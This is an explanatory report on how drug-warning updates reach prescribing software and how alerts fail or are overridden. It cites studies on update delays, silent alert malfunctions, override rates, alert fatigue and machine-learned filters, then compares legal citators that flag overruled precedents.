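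One healthcare organisation had an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who weren't already taking a drug to help them quit. Its list of such drugs included everything that contained varenicline, which at the time meant only a tablet. In 2021 the FDA approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray joined the list automatically, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it, though nobody had edited the rule. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray. Unedited rules at several organisations had a similar problem with timolol, a beta-blocker that people with glaucoma take as eye drops. Heart patients who used the drops appeared to be on a beta-blocker already, so their doctors got no suggestion to prescribe one.

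### Measured delays

Published figures cover only parts of the route. According to a 2015 comparison of drug interaction databases, cited in *The Gap in Electronic Drug Information Resources*, publishers updated the online version of Lexi-Interact daily, Pharmavista and Drug Interaction Facts monthly, and Drug-Reax every three months. These schedules may have changed since.

The best-known figure for the installation delay is up to six months. It comes from *E-prescribing*, an undated Becker's Hospital Review article written when nearly 70% of US doctors prescribed electronically. The article attributes the delay to the step between publishers, who posted new information as soon as they had it, and software companies, which received it only periodically. It repeats a report by the medical website Medscape and doesn't explain how the delay was measured. Six months was the maximum, so the figure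 doesn't show what delay was typical then or is typical now. There seems to be no newer public measurement for prescribing software.

Researchers have measured the installation of updates more carefully for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein and warn nurses about doses outside the limits in a stored drug library. DeLaurentis, Hsu and Bitan (2018), in *Prevalence of wireless smart-pump drug library update delays*, studied 49 US hospitals in 12 health systems over two years. Eleven of the systems had delays, with medians from 22 to 192 days and a maximum of 661 days. The researchers measured each delay from the day a hospital replaced a library to the last alert from the old version, so one forgotten pump could add months to the result.

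Hsu, DeLaurentis and colleagues (2019), in *Unintended Patient Safety Risks*, give a better idea of how long ordinary infusion pumps take to update. In three hospitals, it took at least 6 days for half the pumps to receive a new drug library and at least 15 days for 80% of them. Staff programmed at least 16% of infusions with an outdated library. In two cases the pump gave no warning when it should have, one involving the anaesthetic propofol and the other potassium chloride, which can stop the heart in overdose.

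Hospitals can update pumps faster than this. Parkview Health, a US hospital group, typically gets a new drug library onto 75% of its pumps within 72 hours, according to *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, and sends staff to find the ones in storerooms and ambulances. In *Stakeholder perceptions of smart infusion pumps and drug library updates*, only 18% of the 778 respondents, mainly nurses, knew that a pump could be switched on and still hold an old library.

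Prescribing software usually runs on central servers, so it has no equivalent of the pump in the storeroom, and these figures probably overstate its technical delay. They don't cover the time people take to decide on a change. The most recent evidence on that comes from US health insurers, which have to revise their coverage rules when a drug's label changes. *The timeliness of health plan drug coverage policy changes* (Enright, Beinfeld and colleagues, 2026) followed 858 coverage policies that no longer matched a label the FDA had revised between 2019 and 2022. The median time to an update was 29.7 weeks.

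Insurers updated their policies faster when the FDA had narrowed a drug's approved use. They took a median of 21.4 weeks and had updated about 90% of those policies within two years. The medians for individual insurers ranged from 15.1 to 55.4 weeks, which suggests that much of the delay comes from how a company organises its reviews.

### How delays add up

Suppose a publisher checks the FDA's database every T days, and a change is equally likely to appear at any moment between two checks. If a change appears t days after one check, the publisher finds it T − t days later, at the next check. This delay averages T/2 days and is longest, at T days, for a change that appears just after a check. Checking every three months therefore adds about 45 days on average and 90 at worst, while checking daily adds half a day on average.

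The number of patients exposed to the old advice is then:

patients exposed = new prescriptions per day × sum of the delays in days

In this invented example, a hospital group's doctors write four prescriptions a day that a new warning would cover, each for a different patient.

| Step (invented figures) | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher checks for changes every 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days |
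| An editor codes and reviews the change | 10 days | 10 days |
| The publisher issues a release every 30 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| The hospital group installs releases every 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| **Total** | **73.5 days** | **137 days** |
| **Patients exposed, at four a day** | **294** | **548** |

Installing releases every week instead of every 90 days would cut the average delay to 32 days and the number of patients to 128. Doubling the editor's speed would reduce the number of patients by only 20. A hospital should also time its installations to follow the publisher's releases, because installing each release the day after it comes out cuts the last step from an average of 45 days to one. A chatbot that uses the hospital's installed drug database has the same delay as the prescribing software.

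The formula counts prescriptions written without an alert, not injuries. Some doctors will know about the change from a letter or the news, and most patients who get a risky drug come to no harm. But the formula leaves out everyone who was already taking the drug when the label changed, and it assumes that the alert works once the hospital has installed it.

### The amiodarone alert that stopped working

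Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert for patients on amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that commonly damages the thyroid gland. The software suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year. In February 2013 a researcher, Adam Wright, tried to demonstrate the alert using test patients who should have triggered it, but it did not appear.

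Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the fault to November 2009, when the hospital's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody had updated the rule, which still looked for 40. The hospital fixed the rule the day after the demonstration, more than three years after the code changed.

The alerts had decreased so slowly that hardly anyone could have noticed. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so their doctors still saw the alert. New patients had the new code, but the alert wasn't due until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first twelve months. After that, the number of alerts fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones.

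To estimate how many alerts were missing, the team fitted a trend to the daily counts outside the faulty period, allowing for growth over time and fewer alerts at weekends. The trend predicted 33,293 alerts during the fault, but the software produced only 23,519, so 9,774 (29%) were missing. Fewer patients than that were affected, because the same alert can appear several times for one person.

The team then graphed all 201 active alerts and found a worse case. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed for 850 days, with an estimated 176,708 alerts missing, while the reminders for children of one, three and four kept working. Someone, apparently by accident, had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without specifying any values, so no child could meet them. The edit was missing from the hospital's change log, and the team had to restore old backup tapes to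 find it.

Users reported false alerts at the same hospital much sooner. After a software upgrade, reminders of all kinds appeared 1.24 million times instead of the expected 381,000 or so, and reminders for mammograms and cervical smears appeared in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy. Many doctors complained at once. In another case, a separate service that sorted drugs into classes failed after a server restart and no longer classified any drug as an antiplatelet, the class that includes aspirin. Doctors began seeing alerts to prescribe antiplatelet drugs to heart patients who already took them. Users complained almost immediately, and the fault lasted 19 days.

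A false alert interrupts the doctor, who can then report it. But when an alert is missing, the screen looks exactly as it does when the prescription is safe, so only a doctor who already knows that the patient needs a thyroid test could notice the omission.

### How common such failures are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 11 had four or more a year. Eighteen reported malfunctions linked to changed codes or data fields, and 18 reported malfunctions after upgrades. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

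With only 29 volunteers, the survey can't show how common malfunctions are nationally. It probably undercounts silent ones, since 24 of the officers had learned of malfunctions from users' reports. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), which collected 68 cases from 14 US sites, has the same limitation. False and missing alerts were both common in that collection, but people again learned of malfunctions mainly from users' reports.

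The amiodarone case involved software that Brigham and Women's had written itself and has since replaced. A much larger failure at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, suggests that such problems are not limited to older in-house software. The VA was moving its hospitals in stages to a commercial record system from Oracle Health. Hospitals still on the old system checked new prescriptions against a shared database, which identified each drug by a VA code.

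From October 2020, an error in Oracle Health's software put wrong codes into that database for prescriptions that went through the VA's mail-order pharmacies, which fill about 80% of its outpatient prescriptions. Staff at a hospital on the old system discovered the error on 31 March 2023, according to the VA inspector general's report *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024). By then, checks for interactions, allergies and duplicate drugs had been unreliable for almost two and a half years for patients who used hospitals on both systems.

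Oracle Health corrected the software within a week, but the VA decided to let the wrong codes already in the database expire with the prescriptions, by April 2024. Until then, the data for about 120,000 patients remained wrong, and about 67,000 of them had received care and prescriptions at hospitals on the old system. The VA did not know whether any of them had come to harm. Oracle Health had tested whether data reached the database from the new system, but not whether it was still correct when a hospital on the old system read it.

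Counting alerts every day would catch a sudden failure such as the one that affected lead tests, but would have shown nothing unusual in the first year of the amiodarone fault. Testing the live system with a fictitious patient who had the new amiodarone code, a start date two years earlier and no thyroid test would have revealed that fault on the first day, because the expected alert would not have appeared. Wright and colleagues recommend retesting existing rules after every related change. They also want software that shows which rules depend on a code before anyone changes it.

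### Why UCSF could not deploy its recall messages

Some notices require more detail than any drug code contains. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the FDA built a system to tell patients automatically when a company recalled their medicine. *Automating Individualized Notification of Drug Recalls to Patients* (2026) describes the project, most of which seems to date from around 2019. Every night, the software retrieved the NDCs of newly recalled drugs from an FDA service and searched patients' medication lists for matches. It then sent a message with a link to the recall details through MyChart, the website where UCSF's patients read their records.

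The software worked in tests, but these used only fictitious patients and recalls, and no real patient ever received a message. The obstacle was that the health record listed the prescribed drug under an RxNorm code that doesn't identify the manufacturer. A recall of one company's lisinopril therefore matched every patient with a prescription for that strength. If the company supplied a hypothetical tenth of those patients, nine out of ten messages would go to people with another company's tablets.

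Even the manufacturer's name would not have been enough, because many recalls cover only certain batches (lots). The pharmacy might know which batch a patient received, but the doctor's software did not have that information. Surescripts, a network that carries prescription data between pharmacies and doctors, could have supplied the dispensed drug's NDC for the 70% of UCSF's patients who used a participating pharmacy, but it had no batch numbers.

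Patients often can't check for themselves. As of August 2025, only Colorado, Delaware, Oklahoma, Wyoming and Puerto Rico required pharmacies to print the batch number on the label of a dispensed medicine. The FDA can't impose such a rule, because the states regulate pharmacy practice.

The team showed the message to nine patients in video interviews. All nine understood its purpose and wanted to receive such notices, even ones that might not apply to them. But only two would have opened the link without prompting, and five would have contacted their doctor's office as well as the pharmacy, though the office could only have sent them back to the pharmacy. The team concluded that false alarms would worry patients and add to the clinics' work, and decided not to deploy the system. Nine volunteers are too few to predict how thousands of patients would react, but the missing batch numbers would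 have caused false alarms regardless.

The withdrawal of tazemetostat covered every batch, so batch numbers would not have mattered, and a search of medication lists would have found most of the patients taking it. But UCSF's software would have messaged those patients only if the FDA had listed the withdrawal as a recall.

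## Why clinicians override most warnings

The UCSF team gave up on its recall messages because so many would have been false alarms. Prescribing software has produced false alarms for decades, and doctors usually override them, continuing with the order despite the alert. A new drug warning can therefore appear in the right place at the right time and still fail, because the doctor dismisses it along with the rest.

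### Override rates

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. An override could be appropriate if, for example, the patient had already tolerated the two drugs that triggered the alert.

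| What the alert concerns | Share of alerts that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Risks in older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

(The review's text gives 27% as the lowest figure for appropriate kidney overrides, but one of the studies it lists found 12%.)

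These ranges are too wide for an average to mean much. Hospitals set different thresholds for showing an alert, and each research team wrote its own definition of "appropriate". In *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality found moderately strong evidence that override rates are high, but very weak evidence for any precise figure.

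Newer studies don't show override rates falling. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts they received in 2023. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) covers only the alerts that University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium classed as "very severe". Doctors there had to type a reason and confirm it with a password to override an alert, but they still overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts in two years.

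### When an override is right

Many overrides are justified. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 36 US primary care practices where many irrelevant interaction alerts had already been removed from the software. Prescribers overrode 60% of the remaining alerts. The team reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases), a dangerous drug reaction called serotonin syndrome (34), and harm to the heart (26). Because the sample came from the heaviest overriders, the share of appropriate overrides may be higher among prescribers in general.

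An appropriate override can still leave the patient unprotected. In 121 of the appropriate cases, the prescriber gave "will monitor as recommended" as the reason, but the patient's records showed the monitoring in only 43 of them. Across all reasons, prescribers took the expected action in 214 of the 338 appropriate cases, or 43% of all 496 overrides.

At Leuven, pharmacists reviewed 14,320 overrides and recommended a change in only 453 (3.2%). About half of the hospital's very severe alerts warned that a patient was on two blood thinners. Most of these were false, because the software looked for the second drug up to seven days before and after the new order, and doctors often stop one blood thinner and start another within a week. A doctor who dismissed this alert without reading it would have been right in 99% of the 8,159 overrides the pharmacists reviewed. In the other 88, the patient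 really was on both drugs, and dismissing the alert could have caused a serious bleed.

Doctors may also act on an alert after overriding it. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (Simona, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) followed 154 patients at Geneva University Hospitals whose doctors had overridden a warning about QT prolongation, a change in the heart's electrical activity that can cause sudden death. Within a week, 92% of the patients on the geriatric ward and 81% of those on the orthopaedic ward had an electrocardiogram (ECG), which can detect the problem. Doctors changed the drugs of only three patients, all of whom had dangerously long QT intervals. It's unclear how many of the ECGs the alerts prompted, because hospital patients often have them for other reasons and only five of the requests mentioned QT risk.

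A high override rate alone doesn't prove alert fatigue, the loss of attention to warnings caused by too many irrelevant or repeated ones. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews specified how to tell whether fatigue was present, and that one used the number of alerts. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known baseline. They also note that fatigue should raise override rates for all types of alert. If doctors mainly make mistakes with one type, they may be misjudging that risk, and a clearer message would help more than fewer alerts.

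### Irrelevant alerts, workload or habit

One explanation of alert fatigue is that irrelevant alerts use up doctors' attention. Another is that doctors with too many patients have no time to read alerts, whatever their quality. A third is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop responding to a message they have seen many times.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested all three using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about matters such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and almost 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, or roughly 100 messages a week in total.

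The team had too many alerts to judge the relevance of each, so it counted how often the software repeated an alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Clinicians with more patients or visits, the team's measures of workload, were no less likely to accept reminders. But the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. If one clinician accepted 20% of reminders, a similar clinician who received one more per visit would accept about 14%. The rate was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats.

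These results favour the first explanation over the second, but they come from comparing clinicians, not from an experiment that changed the number of alerts. Visits per year also don't measure whether a clinician was rushed on a particular afternoon. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) did complain of time pressure, and of alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's record for another reason.

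The evidence for drug alerts is weaker than for reminders because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the alerts, which left the acceptance rate almost no room to fall. Repeat alerts were clearly useless, though, because clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode it 99.9% of the time when it appeared again for the same patient.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders, the one for flu vaccination, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and the team cites an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

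### How trivial alerts bury a serious one

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when dangerous orders are rare. In an invented example, a hospital's doctors enter 10,000 drug orders a week, of which 20 are dangerous. The software catches 95% of the dangerous orders but also flags 10% of the harmless ones, so each week it gives 19 correct warnings and 998 false ones.

| Type of order (invented figures) | Orders a week | Alerts a week |
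|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20 | 19 |
| Harmless | 9,980 | 998 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **1,017** |

The probability that an alert matters is:

serious alerts ÷ all alerts = 19 ÷ 1,017 = 1.9%

A doctor who gets ten alerts a day will get a serious one about once every five working days. Overriding every alert would be the right decision 98% of the time, but would let through every dangerous order.

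Catching the twentieth dangerous order would raise the probability only to 2.0%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 3.7%. For one alert in five to matter, the software could flag no more than 0.8% of harmless orders, or 76 a week. In real systems, the share of alerts that were clinically relevant ranged from 8% to 83%, according to one review that AHRQ summarizes, although a relevant alert doesn't necessarily prevent serious harm.

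Suppose a regulator issues a new warning that applies to one order a week at this hospital. The warning accounts for about one alert in 1,000, so a doctor who sees ten alerts a day will see it about once every five months. Unless the software makes the warning look different, it will have the same box and buttons as all the others.

### When to interrupt

A hospital should interrupt the doctor when:

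p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the warning matters for this patient, H is the harm that showing it would prevent if it does, and C is the burden of the interruption, including the doctor's time and reduced attention to later warnings. A committee that approves one alert at a time can easily overlook the reduced attention, because it affects how doctors respond to other alerts.

That damage can be large. Suppose the doctors in the example act on half of the 19 serious alerts each week. If the hospital adds a trivial alert and that share falls to 49%, they miss another 0.19 serious alerts a week, or about ten a year. To be worth adding, the new alert would have to prevent more harm than acting on those ten would have, even ignoring the time doctors spend dismissing it. Nobody seems to have measured this loss of attention well enough to put a reliable figure into the rule, but the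 rule still helps to compare alerts.

By this rule, an alert about a withdrawn drug is easy to justify. After Ipsen withdrew tazemetostat, almost any new order for it was a mistake, so p was close to 1, and the alert would appear only on those rare orders. A general warning of liver damage would appear on every order and change nothing for most patients, so it is much harder to justify as an interruption. The software could show it beside the order instead, where it would distract the doctor less.

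### Fewer and better-targeted alerts

Many hospitals sort alerts into severity tiers, and the practices that Slight and colleagues studied had three. For a life-threatening interaction, the prescriber had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. For a serious one, the prescriber could override the alert by giving a reason. Alerts for less serious interactions appeared without interrupting the prescriber.

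Higher alert tiers stop more orders. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that one specialist hospital intercepted 97% of prescriptions with mandatory alerts, 54% of those with warnings and 1% of those with reminders. The hospital assigned different kinds of error to different tiers, so the tier explains only part of the difference. A severe label also doesn't guarantee attention, since Leuven's doctors overrode most alerts in the top tier.

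The best evidence for showing fewer alerts comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, limited the alerts to drug combinations that matter in intensive care. The units switched one after another in random order, so the researchers could compare units before and after the switch while allowing for changes over time. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk combinations per 1,000 doses given fell by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

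Unlike most research on alerts, this trial measured which drugs patients received rather than how doctors responded to the alerts. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so the 12% combines the effect of removing poor alerts in some units with that of introducing good ones in others.

Hospitals can also repair or remove the worst alerts. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One told doctors to check a new patient's medicines, but appeared if they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another, about isolating infectious patients, surged in April 2023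 even though nobody had changed it, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks.

Removing bad alerts helps, but may not greatly change how people respond to the rest. In one hospital study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts.

Using information about the individual patient can remove many more alerts. AHRQ describes a test of two commercial systems on the same patients. The one that used each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was better at both catching real problems and not flagging harmless orders. In Geneva, 72 of the 154 QT alerts would not have appeared if the software had ignored drugs prescribed for use only as needed. Few patients had taken enough of these drugs in the previous day to be at high risk.

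Genetic tests allow even narrower alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes a warning that appears only for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, which is further evidence against desensitisation.

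Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% of the rest. In Alabama, 70% of the allergy alerts concerned a drug that the patient had already received. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts. They assume that patients who had already received the drug tolerated it, but they did not check for reactions, so the hospital would need to do that first.

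### Making overrides harder

A hard stop blocks an order entirely or until someone else approves it. AHRQ describes two randomised trials of alerts against prescribing certain drugs with warfarin, a blood thinner. An ordinary alert had no detectable effect, while one that was nearly a hard stop cut the odds of doctors prescribing the drugs together by 88%.

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan went nearly as far, requiring doctors to enter a password to order two drugs whose official labels warned against combining them. The password changed every day, and doctors had to get it from a hospital pharmacist. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a year of these alerts. After merging repeats, they counted 170 alerts and found that doctors overrode 111 of them (65%).

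Fatigue is an unlikely explanation for this figure. The alerts appeared 1,449 times in the year, including repeats, and the hospital had about 550 doctors, so each saw fewer than three on average. Doctors who phoned the pharmacy for a password had also clearly noticed the warning. Most of them probably decided the benefit outweighed the risk. The most common pair was a statin with a fibrate, both of which lower blood fats, and doctors sometimes combine them on purpose.

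The researchers found no record of harm from the interactions, but with no cases among 111, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.7%. They also couldn't tell why doctors had overridden the warnings, because nearly all had chosen "others" from the list of reasons.

Hard stops can delay needed treatment, so they are best kept for orders that are almost always wrong. They also have to match the exact terms of a regulator's decision. In the UK, for example, software that blocked avacopan for new patients would have to let existing patients continue taking it until March 2027.

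### Filters that learn from past overrides

Machine learning can be used to predict which alerts a doctor will find useful and hide the others. Researchers at one US academic medical centre estimated that such a filter could reduce medication alerts by 54%, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts*. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on such methods. The studies reported fewer inappropriate alerts, but according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the review, none reported testing its model on data from outside the place where it was developed.

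There seems to be no randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 of machine-learned filtering for drug warnings. The closest study is a pilot by Liang and colleagues (2025) of SmartAlert, which predicts when a repeated blood test will show nothing new and advises against ordering it. The pilot covered 9,270 hospital admissions, but a needless blood test is a much smaller danger than a missed drug warning.

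*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) tested MedGuard, a machine-learned system that looks for mismatches between a patient's drugs and diagnoses. MedGuard raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. That rate is high, but accepting an alert sometimes meant adding a missing diagnosis to the record and leaving the prescription unchanged. The study also had no comparison group.

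The main danger of a learned filter is that it has no data on how doctors respond to a new warning. Suppose doctors have overridden 95% of past alerts about a familiar drug, and a regulator then bans its use in patients with kidney disease. The filter may rely on the older alerts and hide the new one. Doctors then can't respond to it, so the filter never gets the data that would correct the mistake. This mistake is as hard to notice as the missing amiodarone alerts in Boston.

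Filters based on a patient's history carry a similar risk. Suppressing an old allergy alert is reasonable if the patient has taken the drug before, but the same rule could have hidden the March 2026 withdrawal of tazemetostat from the doctors who most needed to know, those whose patients were already taking it. Software that stops repeating an alert after the first override could also hide a warning that the regulator later strengthens.

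A hospital can reduce these risks by exempting new and changed warnings from the filter for several months and by cancelling earlier suppressions whenever a rule changes. It can also keep showing a small random sample of the alerts the filter would hide, and have a pharmacist check how many mattered. Machine learning can instead propose changes for people to approve. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, it produced 1,727 suggestions for narrowing existing alerts (Medical Xpress, 2024). Only 96 matched changes staff later made themselves or what clinicians considered best practice, but those 96 would have removed 9.3% of nearly three million alerts.

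## How lawyers check whether an authority still stands

Lawyers usually have to look up warnings about an authority in a citator, whereas prescribing software warns doctors automatically. Publishers build citators by searching each new opinion for what the judges wrote about earlier ones.

### How a precedent loses force

Lawyers call a case "good law" if courts can still rely on it, which depends on the court. Kirschenfeld (2016) outlines the US hierarchy in *Yellow Flag Fever*. State judges must follow the US Supreme Court on constitutional questions, while decisions from other states can only persuade them. Federal trial judges follow both the Supreme Court and the appeals court for their region. So if the federal appeals court that covers Texas rejects a rule, the one that covers California can still apply it.

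Courts can also overrule a precedent in stages. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court kept the right to abortion that it had recognised in *Roe v. Wade*, but replaced *Roe*'s different rules for each trimester with a test of whether a law placed an "undue burden" on the woman. For the next 30 years, lawyers could rely on *Roe* for the right itself but not for the trimester rules. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court overruled both *Roe* and *Casey*.

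Courts don't always say when they overrule a case. For decades, judges used a test from *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971) to decide whether a government had unlawfully supported religion. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the Supreme Court's majority wrote that it had "long ago abandoned" the test. Only the dissenting justices wrote that the Court was overruling *Lemon*.

A new decision can overrule an old one implicitly, by contradicting it without mentioning it. But the Supreme Court has told lower courts to keep following its precedents until it overrules them itself, even if its later decisions have undermined the reasoning behind them.

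Most negative treatment is milder than this. A court distinguishes a case when it finds that the facts differ too much for the old rule to apply. The rule still applies to facts like those in the original case. Judges can also criticise a decision they still have to follow, or decline to extend it to a new situation.

A legislature can make a precedent obsolete without any action by a court. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Supreme Court interpreted a statute in a way that left workers little time to sue over unequal pay, and Congress changed the statute in 2009. Software that reads only court opinions would miss such a change until a judge mentioned it.

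### Tracking statutes and regulations by date

Official publishers replace the text of a statute or regulation when it changes, and many keep dated copies of earlier versions. The eCFR, for example, lets readers see US federal regulations as they stood on a chosen date as far back as 2017. The UK government's legislation website offers dated versions of many statutes, so lawyers can find the text that governs an old dispute.

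A rule often takes effect some time after it is published. The FDA has already issued its rule on twelve-digit drug codes, but the new format doesn't begin until March 2033. A program that always used the latest published text would apply the rule years too early.

A statute can lose its force without any change to its wording, and dated versions of the text won't show this. Texas kept its ban on gay sex in its penal code for more than 20 years after the Supreme Court struck it down in 2003. Lawyers therefore use citators for statutes and regulations too, to find decisions that have struck down or reinterpreted the text.

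### From a later opinion to a warning flag

Frank Shepard, a publishing salesman, started the first US citator in the 1870s, according to LexisNexis' *Shepard’s Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research*. LexisNexis now owns Shepard's. Its main rival, KeyCite, dates from the 1990s and belongs to Westlaw, the research service of Thomson Reuters. Bloomberg Law has a third, BCite.

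Suppose an editor is processing *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), in which the Supreme Court overruled two recent decisions, *Booth v. Maryland* and *South Carolina v. Gathers*. The editor must first find every reference to those two decisions. Judges give the full citation once and then write "*Booth*", or "id." for the case they have just cited. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*, by Gao of the Free Law Project, describes Eyecite, a free program that locates all these forms. The Free Law Project is a US non-profit that runs CourtListener, a free website of court opinions.

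Next, the editor reads the surrounding passage and decides what the court did to *Booth*. Who wrote the passage matters, because only a majority can overrule. A dissent can still be a clue to what the majority has done, as it was with *Lemon*.

The editor also has to distinguish direct history from citing references, the terms Gao (2025) uses in *Citator Expert Annotation Project*. Direct history covers decisions in the same dispute, such as an appeal court's reversal of a trial court. *Payne* and *Booth* were separate disputes, so *Payne* is a citing reference.

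Finally, the editor attaches a phrase, such as "overruled by", and a symbol, such as a coloured flag. Shepard's takes its phrases from a fixed list ranked by severity, while KeyCite draws them from the language of the opinions. Kirschenfeld found Shepard's slightly more accurate than KeyCite, though Kirschenfeld's article had won a student competition co-sponsored by LexisNexis, which owns Shepard's.

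A flag usually applies to the whole opinion. On KeyCite, a red flag means the case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point a lawyer needs. The legal software company Filevine tries to solve this with a citator that lets a lawyer highlight a passage and ask whether later courts have undercut it, according to *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite With Its Own AI Case Law* (Ambrogi, 2026).

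### How often citators are wrong

In 2018, Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published the largest comparison of citators. Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which the later case cited the earlier one and at least one of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite had labelled the relationship negative. Hellyer then read the opinions to judge which labels were right.

All three citators showed negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 relationships (15%). Shepard's missed or mislabelled 33% of the negative relationships, KeyCite 38% and BCite 72%. According to Ambrogi, these failures include negative treatments that a citator left out, labelled neutral or positive, or labelled negative but described wrongly.

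The last kind can be serious. Hellyer's data included four cases that the Supreme Court later overruled. Each citator misdescribed at least one of them, and one citator misdescribed three, according to *Is it a "Good" Case?*, LLRX's review of the study. Some of these mistakes caused the citators to misdescribe other cases too. Omissions mattered less because they tended to involve unpublished opinions, which usually carry little weight as precedent.

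Hellyer studied only relationships that at least one citator considered negative, and judges cite most cases neutrally or with approval, so these figures don't mean that a third of all cases have the wrong flag. Even within the sample, the most common treatment was mild. A case that a later court has distinguished may still be safe to cite.

The sampling method may also make the citators look better than they are, because it leaves out any negative treatment that all three missed. As a hypothetical example, a citator that failed on 100 of 300 known negative treatments would have a failure rate of 33%. If all three citators missed another 50, its true failure rate would be 150 of 350, or 43%. To find such treatments, someone would have to read a random sample of later opinions chosen without a citator.

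There seems to have been no independent comparison of similar size since 2018. LexisNexis runs its own every year, and *Study Confirms Shepard’s Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite* reports that Shepard’s won for the fifth year running. The company measured how much analysis each citator provides, which doesn't show whether the analysis is correct.

John Rizner, who led the development of Filevine's citator, tried one case on Westlaw and Lexis before a briefing with Ambrogi in 2026. For *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, Westlaw listed 28 published opinions with negative treatment and Lexis listed 13, with an overlap of about 41%. That percentage fits 12 shared opinions out of 29, which would mean that 16 appeared only on Westlaw and one only on Lexis. The result suggests that the two services still disagree, though one case chosen by a competitor can't show which is better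 overall.

### Citators built with AI

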